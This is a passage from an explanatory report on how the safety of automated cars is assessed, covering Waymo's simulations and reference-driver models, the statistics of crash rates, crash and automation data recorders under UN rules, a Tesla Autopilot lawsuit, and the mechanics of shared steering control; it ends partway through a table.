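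Even with a perfect simulator, someone would have to choose which scenes to run. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, who describe Waymo's collision avoidance tests, point out that a hazard could develop in a potentially infinite number of situations. Waymo's tests cover thousands of them, all started by other road users. The company has also tried selecting every fatal crash in one place.

### Fatal crashes with a different driver

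Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. For a 2021 study, Scanlon and colleagues collected the records of fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where Waymo was already carrying passengers. They ran 91 simulations of the 72 crashes they could reconstruct, each time putting a Waymo car in place of one of the first two vehicles to collide. The Waymo car replaced the *initiator*, the road user whose unexpected move led to the crash, in 52 runs and the *responder*, who had to react, in 39.

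When the software was put in the place of the driver who initiated the crash, it avoided every crash, but this is less impressive than it sounds. If the original driver ran a red light, a car that stops at red lights needs no special skill to avoid the crash. Reliably obeying the rules still matters a great deal, because people died when these drivers broke them.

As the responder, the software prevented 82% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury in another 10%. In the remaining 8%, the outcome was much the same as in the original crash. In all of these, another vehicle hit the car from behind, which a driver waiting in a queue can do little to prevent.

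The reconstructions relied on police reports, which don't record exactly how the vehicles moved. The researchers also simulated each case only once, so they didn't measure how much the result would change if a car had been travelling slightly faster or if the software had noticed it slightly later. More careful reconstruction still wouldn't show whether a machine might have new kinds of crash that no person would cause, because all 72 crashes are ones that people had. Scanlon and colleagues accept that their crashes may not represent those that a widely used automated system would have. They all worked for Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the answer.

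The original drivers in Chandler were also a low standard to compare software against. The police reported that many of them were impaired, and others may have been drowsy or distracted. Outperforming them shows that software is better than an impaired driver, but not how it compares with a good one.

### A driver who always pays attention

To set a higher standard, Waymo built NIEON, a model of a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict, meaning someone sober who is looking at the danger when it arises. In a follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that no real person drives so consistently.

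The main difficulty is deciding when such a driver would react. The braking example above assumed 1.5 seconds, and some official tests also use fixed times, such as those in the UN rules for automated lane keeping on motorways, which the follow-up study mentions. But people respond faster when a danger develops quickly, and it is often unclear from what moment to measure their response time. Waymo's model measures it from when the other road user's behaviour departs from what a driver would expect. The engineers fitted the response times to real crashes and near-crashes, then added a second model for the braking and steering.

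The comparison covered 16 of the Chandler cases in which the simulated Waymo car was the responder in a conflict, leaving out crashes in which another vehicle hit it from behind. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the 16 crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON by 84%.

Chance could easily produce a difference of two crashes in 16 even if the software and NIEON were equally good. NIEON also had some help, because it started each conflict with the speed and position of Waymo's car. This isolates the emergency manoeuvre, as intended, but leaves out the driving before the conflict, when an attentive person might have approached faster or slower. Waymo (2022) said that the study was meant to try out a method and did not set exact specifications for the benchmark.

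### The Reference Driver

NIEON's main contribution was a realistic response time. In June 2026 Waymo (2026) announced a fuller model, the Reference Driver or ReD, which also chooses between braking and swerving and can revise its decision as the scene develops. Schumann and colleagues describe this model in a paper, a version of which appeared that month in *Nature Communications*. Three of the seven authors work at Delft University of Technology and four at Waymo.

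The model uses *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, to treat driving as an effort to avoid surprise. At each step it estimates the other car's distance and speed from how large the car looks and how fast it appears to grow. It then simulates a range of ways that car might move, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. If its current plan goes badly in these simulations, a measure of surprise builds up. When this reaches a threshold, the model compares a limited number of new plans and chooses the one that best balances the danger of a crash against problems such as leaving the lane and braking harshly.

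In one run, the model was following another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds when that car braked hard. Perceiving the braking took 0.6 seconds, the surprise took another 0.6 seconds to reach the threshold, and moving the foot between the pedals took 0.2 seconds, so the model's car began to slow after 1.4 seconds.

The researchers adjusted the model by hand until it behaved like people in two situations. In one, the car ahead brakes suddenly; in the other, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, as in a driving-simulator experiment at the University of Leeds. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a third situation from a Canadian simulator study, in which a car turns right without giving way. The model's median reaction time was generally within 0.2 seconds of the median for the 26 people in each version of that test. The model also crashed often in the version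 where most people crashed, and seldom in the other. This is good evidence that the researchers had not merely fitted the model to the first two situations.

The evidence that the model can judge automated cars in general is weaker. The researchers tested it in three kinds of conflict, each with one other vehicle, and the model assumes that vehicle will not react to its actions. It does not account for fog, glare or a pedestrian stepping out from the side. The Leeds and Canadian tests come from English-speaking countries, where habits such as turning right on red may differ from those elsewhere.

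It is also unclear how good this driver is supposed to be. Waymo calls it a careful and competent human driver, but Schumann and colleagues adjusted it to match what people did, including their failures. When the oncoming car headed straight at the driver at a shallow angle, most people in the Leeds experiment crashed, and the model crashed in 82.3% of runs. When the researchers let the model compare ten times as many plans, the crash rate fell to 51.6%. So in that scene, how hard the benchmark is to beat depends largely on one setting that the developers chose. A company that wants its cars to pass would benefit from a reference driver that compares fewer plans.

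Nothing suggests that Waymo chose the setting for this reason, and the setting follows from the stated aim of imitating people. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so academics can examine the choice. But the company uses the model to assess its own cars and is working with regulators and SAE International to agree on how to apply such models. Arkady Zgonnikov of Delft says in IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) that the model could help regulators set clear and measurable requirements for manufacturers. If regulators use it that way, someone other than a manufacturer should probably choose the settings.

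### 275 million miles without a death

None of these methods measures what happens when the software drives. A direct test would be to let the automated cars drive and count the deaths, and a short calculation shows how much driving this would take.

Suppose people cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the American average of the 2010s. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of none in $m$ miles is

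$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda m}$$

To show at 95% confidence that a machine's rate is below the human one, it has to drive so far without a death that a machine with the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting $e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05$ gives

$$m = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

(The same formula, with a rate of one in 100,000 scenes, gives the 300,000 random clips mentioned earlier.)

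One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Even a machine whose true death rate was half the human one would have only a 22% chance of passing the test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Reliably measuring an effect on fatal crashes therefore takes far more driving, over 10 billion miles according to Scanlon and colleagues, who cite Kalra and Paddock (2016) among others.

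Silent miles can't go into this calculation. The formula uses the number of deaths while the machine was driving, and in shadow mode it doesn't drive. If a fleet records 275 million silent miles and nobody dies, that is evidence about the human drivers, but the software might have killed ten people or none if it had been driving. The same is true of the 780 million miles that Tesla reported in 2016, although they are nearly three times the required distance.

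Simulating each disagreement and counting the fatal outcomes could provide estimated deaths to use in the formula instead, but the result would depend on the simulator, the assumed behaviour of other people and the scenes that the cars failed to record. The formula accounts only for chance, so its 95% confidence would not cover these uncertainties. Adding more silent miles would make the estimate look more precise without correcting any mistake in the simulator.

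When a person supervises the machine, its decisions control the car, unlike the untaken decisions in a record. But the person may prevent deaths that the machine would have caused, so miles driven under supervision measure the safety of the person and the machine together.

### What driverless cars have done so far

Driverless taxis provide the evidence that a record of untaken decisions can't, because they have no human driver to step in. The most careful independent analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), released as a preprint in July 2026, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024.

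Companies had to report even trivial contact to the federal government, whereas people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore had to make the two sets of reports comparable. They began with 1,692 records covering several companies, and removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those on private land, those that weren't really crashes and those in which a person had been driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of them to the police. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of these, and 64 happened with nobody at the wheel.

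Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The researchers judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they call the subjectivity of this judgement perhaps the study's main limitation. They found some support for their judgements in the crash records, which showed police involvement in 68% of the crashes they thought reportable but only 16% of those they thought too minor.

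The roads may also have differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The study left out motorways for both, but it had no figures for how far each drove at each speed limit, so quieter streets might explain part of the gap in crash rates. Teoh and colleagues also observe that a crash rate below the human average doesn't make a car "safe", since that average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

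Waymo had no fatal crash in those 50 million miles. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on comparable roads, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, 50 million miles would produce 1.1 fatal crashes on average, with a one in three chance of none, so the absence of fatal crashes over that distance proves very little.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation above. But the company's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries, so they can't be used in a formula that counts only deaths. The calculation also assumes a constant death rate, and the software changed during those miles.

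The table gives both sets of results as crashes per million miles.

| Crashes counted | Waymo's driverless cars | Human drivers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that a reasonable person might report, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | Teoh and colleagues |
| Those with an injury, 2021–2024 | 0.28 | 1.49 | Teoh and colleagues |
| Those with any reported injury, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | Waymo |
| Those with a serious injury or a death, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | Waymo |

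The two injury rates differ partly because the researchers and the company calculate them differently. Waymo includes any alleged injury, and it raises the human figure to allow for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that go unreported to the police. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Even so, the two estimates of the reduction in injury crashes are almost the same, at 81% and 82%. One reason for the reductions may be that driverless cars often travel empty. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 crashed cars had nobody in them, so there were fewer people to injure.

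Waymo reports 95% (55) fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. The company chose the methods and the benchmark, but its crash data come from reports it must file with the government, and it publishes the reports' identification numbers so that others can check its work.

These results also allow a rough check on the 2021 reconstructions, in which the only crashes the simulated car could do nothing about were those where another vehicle hit it from behind. On real roads, Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the vehicle in front. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often than they hit human drivers' cars, though this difference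 may be due to chance. The simulation was therefore right about where the software would help least. That is encouraging for the method, though the crashes in Chandler were all fatal and few of the later ones were serious.

The check is possible only for Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies have to report their driverless cars' crashes but not the distances those cars cover, and they haven't volunteered the distances. Without that information, nobody outside these companies can calculate how often their cars crash.

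## Who should keep the record, and what must cars record today?

The company that built the automation often holds the best evidence about a single crash, as it does for crash statistics. Suppose a car with a level 3 system is driving itself towards the stopped van. At 14:32:01 the system asks the person to take over. They take the wheel at 14:32:05, pull out round the van, and hit a cyclist at 14:32:08.

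An investigator would want three kinds of data. *Crash data* covers the car's speed, braking and steering, and the force of the impact. *Control data* shows who was driving and when that changed. Here, it would show that the person had been in control for three seconds. *Decision data* shows what the software perceived and planned, such as whether it had detected the cyclist before handing over. If the software was running in the background while the person drove, this data also includes what it would have done. Regulators began with crash data and are now adding control data, but they ask for little decision data.

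### The crash recorder

Most new cars have an *event data recorder* (EDR), which stores a few seconds of data when a crash triggers it. UN Regulation 160 governs these recorders in cars and vans in Europe and many other countries. The text on EUR-Lex excludes the vehicle's identification number, its location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event from the data it covers. This protects privacy, but nobody can tell from the stored data alone which crash they came from.

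A car that kills a cyclist may save no crash data. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary of the research company TRL's advice to the British government, explain that an event data recorder (EDR) typically saves data only when a crash is severe enough to set off the airbags. A car can kill a cyclist without slowing down enough for that.

The UN's experts are working on a stricter version. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that summarises their working papers, it would add automatic emergency braking as a trigger, treat collisions with pedestrians and cyclists as separate events, and include data from driver monitoring. From September 2031, countries would no longer have to accept new approvals under the older version. In March 2026 the experts also settled on ten samples a second instead of two, although carmakers objected to the burden. At 50 km/h,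 a car travels 7 metres between samples at two a second and 1.4 metres at ten. That difference could determine whether a reconstruction shows the driver braking before or after a cyclist came into view.

American rules specify what an EDR must record but don't require carmakers to fit one. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) increased the required recording time before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, and gave carmakers several years to comply.

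### A recorder for automated driving

The *data storage system for automated driving* (DSSAD) is meant to fill the gap in control data. Chen and Hynd compare it to an aircraft's black box. It writes a time-stamped entry whenever the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, detects a collision or has a severe failure. In the example, these entries would give the three times, so no one would have to rely on the driver's memory.

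A more serious event also triggers a detailed recording, with measurements at short intervals. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the UN's guidance, a collision is one such trigger, and the recording includes the car's movements and information from its sensors. In February 2026 the experts agreed on a definition of "detected objects" for the DSSAD, so the requirements cover some decision data. The published summaries don't mention the paths the software considered and rejected, or what it would have done while a person was driving.

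The drafts originally left open whether the recording had to include camera images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes an April 2026 correction that made them mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. The final text incorporated further changes to the recording requirements in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). None of the summaries of these changes gives a different interval, so 7 seconds on each side appears to be the adopted figure.

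At 50 km/h, a 7-second recording covers the last 97 metres before a crash, which is enough for the scene with the van but too short for some handovers. In one American crash investigation that the British transport ministry presented to the experts in May 2026, the car gave a 5-second alert and then an 8-second one before a third alert for the driver to put their hands on the wheel. A recording that began 7 seconds before the crash would have missed the start of that sequence. The DSSAD's time-stamped entries avoid this problem for an automated driving system because they are made whether or not a crash follows.

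Near misses are harder to record. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists an analysis of *time to collision* that the European Commission presented in autumn 2025. This measure is the gap to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so the van 60 metres ahead is 4.3 seconds away. If the recorder saved everything below 1.5 seconds, a driver approaching a queue at 30 km/h would trigger it 12 metres from the last car, even though firm but ordinary braking would still stop the car in time. The experts have postponed near misses to a second phase of work and first want to clarify what such recordings would contribute to safety. For lorries, carmakers and their suppliers similarly argue that sudden braking is too common to serve as a trigger if the recorder must keep its data for months.

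### A regulation that is adopted but not yet in force

These requirements belong to UN Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general. The UN's vehicle forum approved it on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the member states of the underlying treaty on 30 July, and still called the text a draft. It becomes law unless more than a fifth of those states object within six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave an earlier estimate of about a month. A state that objects, or gives notice that it won't apply the regulation from the date it enters into force, isn't bound by it on that date.

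The regulation also sets rules for how a car hands over control to a person. It relies more on the manufacturer's own safety case and on monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests. Besides helping to investigate crashes, the recorder therefore lets an authority compare what a car did with what its manufacturer claimed it would do.

The forum approved a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, for countries that belong to a different treaty, including the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is then expected to begin its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, though it can report that it is unable to do so. American federal rules have no equivalent of the DSSAD so far, but California's vehicle code requires self-driving cars to save their sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, over four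 times as long as the UN interval for images.

China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497, took effect earlier, at the start of 2026. Wider requirements for level 3 and 4 cars should follow in July 2027, according to a Mobileye analysis reported in AutoTechInsight's *Mobileye highlights key ADAS regulations shaping 2026*. China's delegate told the UN experts in January that the national rules build on the global draft and add more detail (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

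### Proposals that go further

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states. They took the idea from aircraft flight recorders, and called the black box "ethical" because it is meant to help find out how and why a machine caused an accident, so that someone can be held to account. A speed trace shows that a car didn't slow for a cyclist, but the ethical black box should also show whether the software missed the cyclist, mistook them for something else, or detected them correctly and planned badly.

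How well this works depends on the software. If a program lists the objects around the car and then chooses a path, investigators can read those intermediate results. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering may have no such list, and its millions of internal numbers don't explain why it steered as it did. The recorder could instead save the images and the exact software version, so that investigators could run the same program again on altered scenes. This would require the manufacturer to preserve every version it has released and let outsiders run them.

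*Governing AI safety through independent audits* (2021), by Gregory Falco and his co-authors, calls for black-box records of how highly automated systems operate, independent auditors and public disclosure. It argues that principles of good conduct achieve little when nobody outside the company can check them. Disclosure also lets competitors learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. Companies can object that detailed records would reveal how their software works, which is a reason to publish the findings and leave the raw data with the auditors.

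The British Standards Institution's proposal, *digital commentary driving*, is based on advanced driving lessons in which learners say aloud what they see and what they intend to do. A car would give a similar commentary in a standard data format. At the van, it might report "stationary vehicle, 60 metres; oncoming lane clear; braking". An assessor could use hours of uneventful driving to check whether the software detects hazards in good time, without waiting for a crash.

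The commentary would need little storage. If a car recorded 20 numbers for each of 50 objects, ten times a second, an hour's commentary would take up about 144 megabytes, compared with 18 gigabytes for the video from the eight cameras described earlier. But the commentary would omit a cyclist whom the software failed to detect, so the assessor also needs an independent view of the road. The commentary must also come from the data that the software used to make its decision, because a separate program that composed explanations afterwards could produce sensible ones for a bad decision.

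The table compares what the main rules and proposals ask for.

| Rule or proposal | Crash data | Control data | Decision data |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 160 (crash recorder) | Yes | Status of some assistance features | No |
| UN Regulation 185 (DSSAD) | Yes, after a trigger | Yes | In part: images and detected objects |
| American crash recorder rule | Yes, if the car has a recorder | No | No |
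| Ethical black box | Yes | Yes | Yes, continuously |
| Digital commentary driving | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | Yes, continuously |

### Data that Tesla said it didn't have

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, according to an Electrek report relayed by the Chinese site 凤凰网 (2026).

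The plaintiffs had struggled to get the car's data. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it didn't have key data from the crash, but a hacker working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from a chip in the car. Tesla then acknowledged that a copy had been on its own servers all along. Its lawyers denied that the company had deliberately hidden the data. The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that the software had detected the danger ahead. Tesla blamed McGee, who was overriding the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

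Tesla's appeal was still pending in November 2026. Tesla attributes the crash to the driver's recklessness and denies any defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce support the appeal, as do the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The plaintiffs reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

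The new UN regulation would not have prevented the dispute over the data, because Autopilot is level 2 driver assistance and the DSSAD requirements apply only to automated driving systems. Even for those systems, the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* allows a manufacturer to store the data outside the vehicle. Investigators must be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, but they can do so only if the manufacturer has kept the data and can find them.

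### Who should have access?

Manufacturers have reasons to want to hold the data themselves. They know what each field means, they can protect a server better than a wrecked car, and the data may reveal trade secrets. Common formats weaken the first reason, because they make the fields easier for others to interpret. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) defines one such format, and notes that in a car without a human driver the automation's record could be the only account of a collision. That record would come from a system whose maker may be a defendant.

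A manufacturer could keep a copy of the record while the car retains the original until its owner or an investigator releases it. The car could also send a digital fingerprint of the file to an independent body at the time of the crash. Anyone could later use the fingerprint to check whether the file had changed, and the independent body would hold no footage. A court could also treat missing data as evidence against the company that was supposed to keep them.

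Privacy is a reason not to give everyone access. Fourteen seconds of images may show passers-by who have nothing to do with the crash, and a log of every time the automation switched on or off reveals when somebody drove. The draft UN guidance would let people see activations and deactivations on the car's display, but allows access to the times to be restricted. In the United States, a 2015 federal law makes crash recorder data the property of the car's owner or lessee, and others generally need consent or a court order to retrieve it. Continuous records such as the ethical black box would need stricter limits, because they also cover every uneventful journey. Deleting routine data after a few days and keeping only what an investigation needs would remove much of the risk, but it would also discard evidence of bad driving patterns that emerge only over a longer period.

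According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed that DSSAD data could be used to settle liability, though this was not the primary goal. Lawyers will use the data for that purpose anyway. Chen and Hynd note that under the British liability rules described earlier, a DSSAD entry can confirm that the automation was in control. The exact moment of a handover could then be worth millions. If a system switched itself off a second before impact, a person would formally be in control but unable to prevent the crash. NHTSA's crash-reporting order deals with this by counting any system that was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash.

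### "The machine would have avoided this"

Suppose the driver who passed the van had been driving unaided, with the automation in shadow mode, and had hit the cyclist. The log contains the entry "brake". The cyclist's lawyer might present it as proof that the driver was careless, and the manufacturer, if it were also being sued, would have good reason to supply it.

The entry has some value as evidence about the scene. If the log shows that the cameras had a clear view of the cyclist for three seconds, the driver will find it hard to claim that nobody could have seen the cyclist, and a court can check the log against the images. The claim that the car would have stopped safely is a prediction, and it becomes less reliable the further it extends past the moment when the driver and the machine disagreed.

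Even a correct prediction of what the machine would have done doesn't establish that the driver was at fault. Courts generally ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, and such a person can't see in every direction at once and takes a second or more to react. A machine with cameras on every side may avoid a crash that no careful person could. Using the machine as the standard would make drivers liable for such crashes, and the standard would rise with each software update.

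Another danger is that a manufacturer free to choose which entries to disclose might release only those in which its software did better than the driver. A fair rule would admit the software's prediction as evidence only if both sides received the raw data and the software version, and if an independent expert could rerun the scene with slightly different speeds and timings. The driver should also be able to see how often the same software had planned to brake unnecessarily, since software that brakes too often will sometimes be right by chance.

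The same entry can count against the manufacturer. If the car's software detected the danger and would have braked, the victim's family may ask why the car didn't at least sound a warning. The manufacturer could answer that the software was still experimental and that its false alarms would have caused other crashes. To support that answer, it would have to disclose the rest of the log.

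## Why can two drivers on one steering wheel conflict or oscillate?

Software in shadow mode can misjudge the stopped van without affecting the car. If the same software controls a motor on the steering column, the driver feels the misjudgement through the wheel. The driver also feels the motor when the software's plan is sensible but differs from their own.

People who object to shared steering often merge two complaints. The driver and the automation may aim for different paths, so that they push against each other and the car follows neither path. Or they may aim for the same path and both correct the same error, so that the car receives twice the correction it needs and overshoots. Either problem can happen without the other, so they need separate treatment.

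### Two springs on one wheel

A driver's arms act like a spring. If something pushes the steering wheel away from where the driver is holding it, the arms push back, harder the further the wheel moves. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model the arms as a mass, a spring and a damper, and give the motor a controller that imitates a spring and a damper.

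Once the wheel has stopped moving, only the springs matter. Suppose the driver aims for the angle $\theta_h$ with stiffness $K_h$, and the automation aims for $\theta_a$ with stiffness $K_a$. Leaving out the tyres, the wheel stops at the angle $\theta$ where the two torques cancel:

$$K_h(\theta_h - \theta) + K_a(\theta_a - \theta) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = \frac{K_h\theta_h + K_a\theta_a}{K_h + K_a}$$

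The wheel settles at an average of the two target angles, weighted by how stiffly the driver and the automation each hold it. Suppose the driver tries to turn the wheel 30° left to pass a van, and the automation tries to turn it 30° right to pass on the other side. If they are equally stiff, the wheel stays in the middle and the car drives straight into the van.

If the driver is twice as stiff as the automation, with $K_h$ at 4 newton-metres per radian and $K_a$ at 2 (values invented for easy arithmetic), the wheel settles 10° left, 20° short of the driver's target and 40° away from the automation's. Each side holds about 1.4 newton-metres, equivalent to hanging three-quarters of a kilogram from the rim. That force is light, but it is enough to ruin the manoeuvre. In a medium-sized car, turning the wheel 30° would move the car roughly 2.4 metres sideways over the next 20 metres of road,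 but turning it 10° would move the car only 0.8 metres, and it would hit the van's rear corner.

The tyres act as a third spring, which pulls the wheel towards straight ahead. If their stiffness were also 2 newton-metres per radian, the wheel would settle at 7.5° instead of 10°. Drivers are used to this pull from ordinary driving and allow for it without thinking, but they can't see the plan that determines the motor's pull.

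The two targets can differ even with no van in the road. Marcano and colleagues point out that people usually cut a bend slightly rather than follow the middle of the lane, so a motor that holds the car to the middle will push against a driver who is doing nothing wrong. They recommend basing the automation's path on how people drive. That removes the everyday disagreements but not those caused by faulty perception. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control*, the source of the torque equation given earlier, mentions that the automation may misjudge the radius of a curve or keep to the middle of a lane that has an obstacle in it.

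### What a driver does when the wheel resists

A driver who meets resistance usually tenses their arms. The muscles that turn the wheel left and those that turn it right contract together, which stiffens the arms without moving them. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) treat gripping harder and tensing as the driver's way of overriding the automation, and relaxing with the hands still on the wheel as giving way to it. Stiffness also depends on posture and on whether the driver has one or both hands on the wheel, so the same motor can feel weak at one moment and strong at the next.

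In the example, if the driver tenses their arms and raises their stiffness from 4 to 10 newton-metres per radian, the wheel moves from 10° to 20° left. However much the driver tenses, the wheel never reaches 30°, because the motor's spring always has some effect. The driver can instead aim further left than they need to go. With the original stiffness of 4, aiming for 60° brings the wheel to 30°, and the driver and the motor then each apply 2.1 newton-metres against each other.

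Aiming past the target carries a risk that tensing doesn't. If the automation suddenly switches off, a driver who was aiming for 60° to get 30° will turn the wheel to 60° until they notice and turn back, whereas a tense driver who was aiming for 30° ends up at 30°.

Much also depends on how the motor responds to a long disagreement. A pure spring pushes equally hard for as long as the wheel stays in the same place. The controller in Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulator at the University of Michigan adds a second term, which sums the difference between the target and actual angles over time:

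$$\tau_a = k_p(\theta_a - \theta) + k_i\int(\theta_a - \theta)\,dt$$

With the second term, the motor pushes harder the longer the driver resists. Engineers use such terms to remove small lasting errors, like the one a steady crosswind causes. The controller can't distinguish a crosswind from a driver who disagrees, so it would slowly overpower the driver until the motor reached its maximum torque (66 newton-metres in this simulator, far more than anyone would allow in a customer's car). The Michigan team reduced the problem by recalculating the target path every 0.3 seconds, starting from the current steering angle. If the driver has begun to turn left, the new path takes the turn into account.

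A cap on the motor's torque, like the one in the Tokyo simulator described earlier, lets the driver overpower the motor. But a startled driver may not realise they need to push harder, and at 50 km/h each second of hesitation takes the car 14 metres closer to the van.

### When a computer blends the commands

In a steer-by-wire car, software can calculate the average itself. Marcano and colleagues write the blend as

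$$u = \lambda u_a + (1-\lambda)u_d$$

where $u_d$ is the driver's command, $u_a$ is the automation's, and $\lambda$ is the automation's share, from 0 to 1. (Wang and colleagues attach $\lambda$ to the driver instead, so a value of 0.8 means the opposite in their review.) If the automation's share is one-third, commands of 30° left and 30° right give 10° left, exactly as in the second spring example. Some airliners combine their two pilots' sidesticks in a similar way, by adding the inputs together.

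The car behaves the same in both designs, but the driver feels the resistance only with a steering column. There, the wheel stops at 10° and pushes back, so the driver immediately feels that something is resisting and how strongly. With input mixing, the steering wheel can turn freely to 30° while the road wheels respond as if it had turned only 10°. The driver finds out when the car fails to move over, and even then can't easily tell whether the automation has overridden them, the road is icy, or the steering has failed. Marcano and colleagues therefore consider force feedback necessary in these cars too. The designer has to decide how much of the disagreement the feedback should convey.

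The blend spares the driver the physical struggle, and software can filter out a dangerous jerk of the wheel before it reaches the tyres. But a driver who disagrees with the automation has to turn the wheel further than the angle they want. To get 30° left when the automation commands 30° right, they have to turn the wheel to 60° left if the automation's share is one-third, and to 270° left if its share is 80%. If its share is 100%, turning the wheel has no effect.

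*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) reports simulations of this arrangement with a computer model of the driver. When the driver and the automation followed the same path, giving the automation a larger share of control reduced the driver's effort and kept the car closer to the path. When the driver steered to avoid an obstacle and the automation didn't, the larger share made the driver work harder to prevent a crash. No fixed share therefore suits both situations.

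The study's remedy was to detect a disagreement and switch the shares of control automatically, but the driver's steering input then dropped suddenly. This is probably because a driver who is holding the wheel at 60° to get 30° will get the full 60° if the automation's share falls to zero. They then have to halve their input almost instantly, which a simulated driver can do more reliably than a frightened person.

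### Drivers and machines that anticipate each other

So far, the driver and the automation have each kept to a fixed target. In practice, a driver may learn that the automation is pushing back and allow for it, and an engineer may program the automation to allow for the driver. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do, describes how the two then interact.

In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver’s Steering Interaction*, Na and Cole simulated a car travelling at 20 m/s when a pedestrian runs into the road. The driver steers right, while a collision avoidance system steers left by adding its own angle to the driver's. Na and Cole chose this scene because drivers in an earlier simulator experiment had steered against such a system. Each side tries to stay near its own path without unnecessary steering. The paper compares four ways the two might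 take account of each other.

A one-step version with invented numbers reproduces the main pattern. Suppose the driver wants the car to move 1 metre to the right and the automation's target is 1 metre to the left. Let $u_d$ and $u_a$ be the sideways movement that each one's steering causes, with right counted as positive, so the car moves by $y = u_d + u_a$. Each side minimises the square of its miss plus the square of its own steering:

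$$J_d = (y-1)^2 + u_d^2 \qquad\qquad J_a = (y+1)^2 + u_a^2$$

If each ignores the other, the driver steers 0.5 metres to the right, the best compromise between missing the target and steering hard, and the automation steers 0.5 metres to the left. The car goes straight. If the driver now allows for the automation's steering, their best choice becomes $u_d = (1-u_a)/2$, or 0.75 metres to the right. The automation likewise moves to 0.75 metres to the left, which makes the driver's next choice 0.875, and so on. Both end up at 1 metre, steering twice as hard as at the start, and the car still goes straight. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing only its own action.

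In a *Stackelberg* game, one side is the leader and chooses its action knowing how the other will respond. In a *cooperative* game, each side takes into account the other's miss as well as its own. The table gives the results for all four.

| How they take account of each other | Driver's steering | Automation's steering | Where the car goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 0.5 m right | 0.5 m left | Straight on |
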